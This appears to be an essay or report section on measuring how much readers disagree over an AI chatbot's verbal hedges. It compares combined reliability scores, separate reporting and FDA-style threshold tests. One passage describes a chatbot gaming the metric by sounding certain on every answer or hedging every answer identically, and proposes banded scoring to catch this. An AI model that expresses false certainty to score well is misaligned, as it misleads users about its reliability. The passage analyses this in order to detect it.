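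Researchers can also measure how much of the spread comes from the wording by giving the same people two versions. Suppose the panel's standard deviation is 19 points for "rain is possible" and 5 points for "there is about a 35% chance of rain". Because the readers are the same, the 14-point difference must come from the wording, apart from chance and within-reader variation, and the developer can fairly be held responsible for it. The remaining 5 points may come from differences between the readers, or from a problem that neither wording solves.

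### No natural target

Yeh and colleagues left the concentration unchanged because they saw no "natural target" for it. They could correct the mean by comparing it with how often answers were right, but there is no comparable standard for how much readers should agree. For example, knowing whether Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't help determine how closely people should agree on what "probably" means.

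They are right about that, but less variance can be better even without a target. As long as the average reading stays the same, less variance always means less squared error. Zero variance would be ideal but is probably out of reach, since people vary a little even when they read a percentage. A more realistic standard is how much the same readers vary when they read a plain number. When people will use the answer to make a particular decision, the consequences of that decision can also help set a target, as they do for medicine labels.

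### Vague words for vague evidence

Sometimes a forecaster knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 50%. "Possible" may then seem more honest than "35%", and readers' disagreement about what the word means may seem to reflect the uncertainty in the evidence.

No individual reader sees the disagreement, so when reader A takes an answer to mean 10% and reader D takes it to mean 50%, neither learns that the evidence is thin. Both would learn this from "somewhere between 20 and 50%, because the forecasts conflict." Honesty about weak evidence requires each reader to come away with a wide range, which they can do while agreeing closely on what the text means.

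The objection is stronger when the model has no sensible range to give, because an invented range would be worse than a vague word. People may not need a range in that case anyway. One of Warren's interviewees used an AI's confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself". If a vague hedge leads everyone to check the answer, it hardly matters that they would have written down different percentages. "I couldn't find good evidence on this, so check with a pharmacist" would be a clearer way to prompt that check.

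### Ambiguity that serves a purpose

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* against AI systems that settle on a single meaning when several are legitimate. A parent may ask whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, or an employer may ask which candidate is the most "qualified". Working out what such words should mean is part of the decision, and a model that chooses a meaning for people can take that part away from them. Ambiguity also helps groups cooperate, because people with different goals can support the same policy as long as nobody forces them to define its terms. Training a chatbot to minimise every kind of disagreement between readers could therefore weaken people's control over their decisions and make cooperation harder.

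Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object to every attempt to be precise, and they leave out terms that clearly have one correct sense in context. The chance of stomach bleeding isn't a contested value, and nobody benefits when one doctor reads it as 5% and another as 0.1%.

A sentence can express both a probability and a value judgment. In "this film is probably appropriate for a ten-year-old", people may differ over both "probably" and "appropriate". A study could specify the event, such as "the film contains no scenes of violence", and measure only how people read the probability. The AI's answer could give two views of what is appropriate and leave the choice to the parent. Readers might then agree completely about what the answer says but disagree about whether to let the child watch.

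### Agreement gained by sounding certain

The most worrying objection is that scoring developers on reader disagreement could encourage them to make chatbots overconfident. People agree most about expressions near the ends of the probability scale, so a chatbot could reduce disagreement by writing "it will rain" every time. If everyone took this to mean 100% and the true chance was 35%, the variance in readers' interpretations would fall to zero, but the average squared error would rise from 0.255 to 0.65.

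A chatbot could also increase agreement among readers by attaching the same hedge to every answer. Yona and colleagues describe a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and readers could all agree on what "60%" means, but its confidence doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Hedges can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even when readers differ over what the hedges mean. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted right moves more often than wrong ones, and hedging the wrong moves widened that gap from 22 to 38 percentage points. A developer who deleted such hedges to make readers agree would lose that benefit.

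A related measure has the same weakness, and its remedy could work here too. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning as

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

where decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds and confidence is how certain the model is, both from 0 to 1. A model that is usually confident can get a high average just by always sounding decisive. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 on 90 answers and 0.30 on ten, and it sounds completely certain every time. It averages 0.885. The paper therefore also calculates a score for each band of confidence and averages the bands according to their width, so that a crowded band can't dominate. With two equally wide bands, the same model would get (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625.

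Reader spread could be reported in the same way, with separate figures for answers to which the model assigns a probability of 10%, 50%, 90% and so on. A chatbot that made every answer sound certain would then be compared with others within each band, and readers' average estimates would be far too high in the lower bands. Developers could still game the measure, but this would be fairly easy to spot.

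### Adding it to a reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to make reader disagreement count is to add reader agreement to that average as a fourth component.

The average would be hard to interpret. A chatbot that scored 0.9 on the first three parts and 0.5 on agreement would average 0.8, the same as one that scored 0.8 on all four, although only the first chatbot's readers are badly divided. The agreement score would also depend on the researcher's choice of reference variance, as it did for the panel.

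Averaging can also hide the answers that matter most. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time but otherwise behaves well could still have an excellent average. Similarly, a chatbot's readers might agree about hundreds of harmless replies but disagree about the one that describes a dangerous drug interaction.

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) conclude in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that one number can't fully describe a system that writes text. They describe an analysis of summaries in which language quality had almost no correlation with how well the summary covered its source. Reader agreement and calibration look like a similar pair, since a chatbot can easily have one without the other.

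If a single number is required, the readers' average squared error is a better choice than an ad hoc weighted average. It counts disagreement by exactly the amount of error that disagreement adds, so nobody has to choose a weight for it. It also rises when readers agree on something false. However, it only works for questions with known outcomes, and it doesn't show how much of the error comes from disagreement and how much is shared by all readers.

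### Reporting it separately

A developer could instead publish how much readers' interpretations vary, alongside calibration and accuracy. A useful entry might state that 200 people read replies containing "possible" and took it to mean 35% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. It might add that the standard deviation was 5 points when the same people read replies that gave a percentage. The entry would also include a histogram, to show whether readers split into two groups, and an estimate of how much each person's own readings vary, based on people who did the task twice.

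Reporting disagreement separately avoids most of the problems with a combined score, because people who care about disagreement can see it and a good result elsewhere can't cancel it out. The figures would need regular updates. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, and a new model or even a new prompt could change which hedges the chatbot uses and where it puts them.

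Most people won't know how to interpret a separate figure for reader disagreement. A standard deviation of 19 points could be harmless for a reply about the weather and dangerous for one about a drug.

### Warning when readers cross a threshold

Medicine regulators deal with this by deciding in advance what people have to understand. In its 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to identify the messages with the greatest consequences for the consumer and set a target for each, which can be higher for more serious messages. A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of participants who understood is above the target. The study also has to include enough people with low literacy to examine them as a group.

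The European guideline describes a smaller test, in which at least 16 of 20 people must find and understand the answer to each question. Companies can't offset a bad result on one question with a good result on another. That rule is sensible for chatbots too, though 20 people are too few to establish much. By the American method, 16 correct answers out of 20 wouldn't even show that 60% of the public understands the information.

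The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) also distinguishes between kinds of mistake. It covers tests of whether people can tell from a label if a drug is suitable for them. Some people wrongly decide to take the drug, and others wrongly decide not to. The company has to choose beforehand which result matters most.

Suppose 200 people read a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen, and the 100 with a history of ulcers shouldn't take it. Of those 100, 15 decide to take it. Of the 100 who could take it, 30 decide against it. Overall, 77.5% choose correctly. But the 30 who go without may only have a sore back for longer, while the 15 could end up in hospital, so the developer would probably care most about the 85% of at-risk readers who chose correctly. If the target were 80%, the reply would still fail, because the confidence interval for 85 out of 100 starts at about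 77%.

A researcher could instead apply one threshold to everyone's readings, as in the picnic example, so that differences in caution don't affect the result. The developer would get a warning if too many readings fell on the wrong side. When nobody knows which side is right, the warning could depend on how evenly the readers are split.

A threshold test ignores differences that don't matter. If one reader estimates a risk at 0.1% and another at 0.5%, their estimates differ by a factor of five, but no warning is needed if both would take the tablet and both should. The test also makes it harder for an answer to score well by sounding certain, because a confident answer that moves every reader to the wrong side of the threshold fails completely.

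Its main limitation is that someone has to know what the decision is. A medicine label covers one product, while a chatbot's next user may ask about anything. People may also have good reasons to act at different thresholds. A chatbot writes new text for each conversation, so no panel can read every reply before it goes out. The FDA also says in its guidance that understanding a label doesn't predict what people will do with the drug.

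Threshold warnings therefore suit a limited set of common questions with serious consequences, such as whether to take a painkiller with an ulcer or whether chest pain can wait until morning. Developers could test the chatbot's usual wording for these questions, add a number beside the hedge if readers fall on both sides of the threshold, and test again. For other questions, reporting reader spread separately is more practical.
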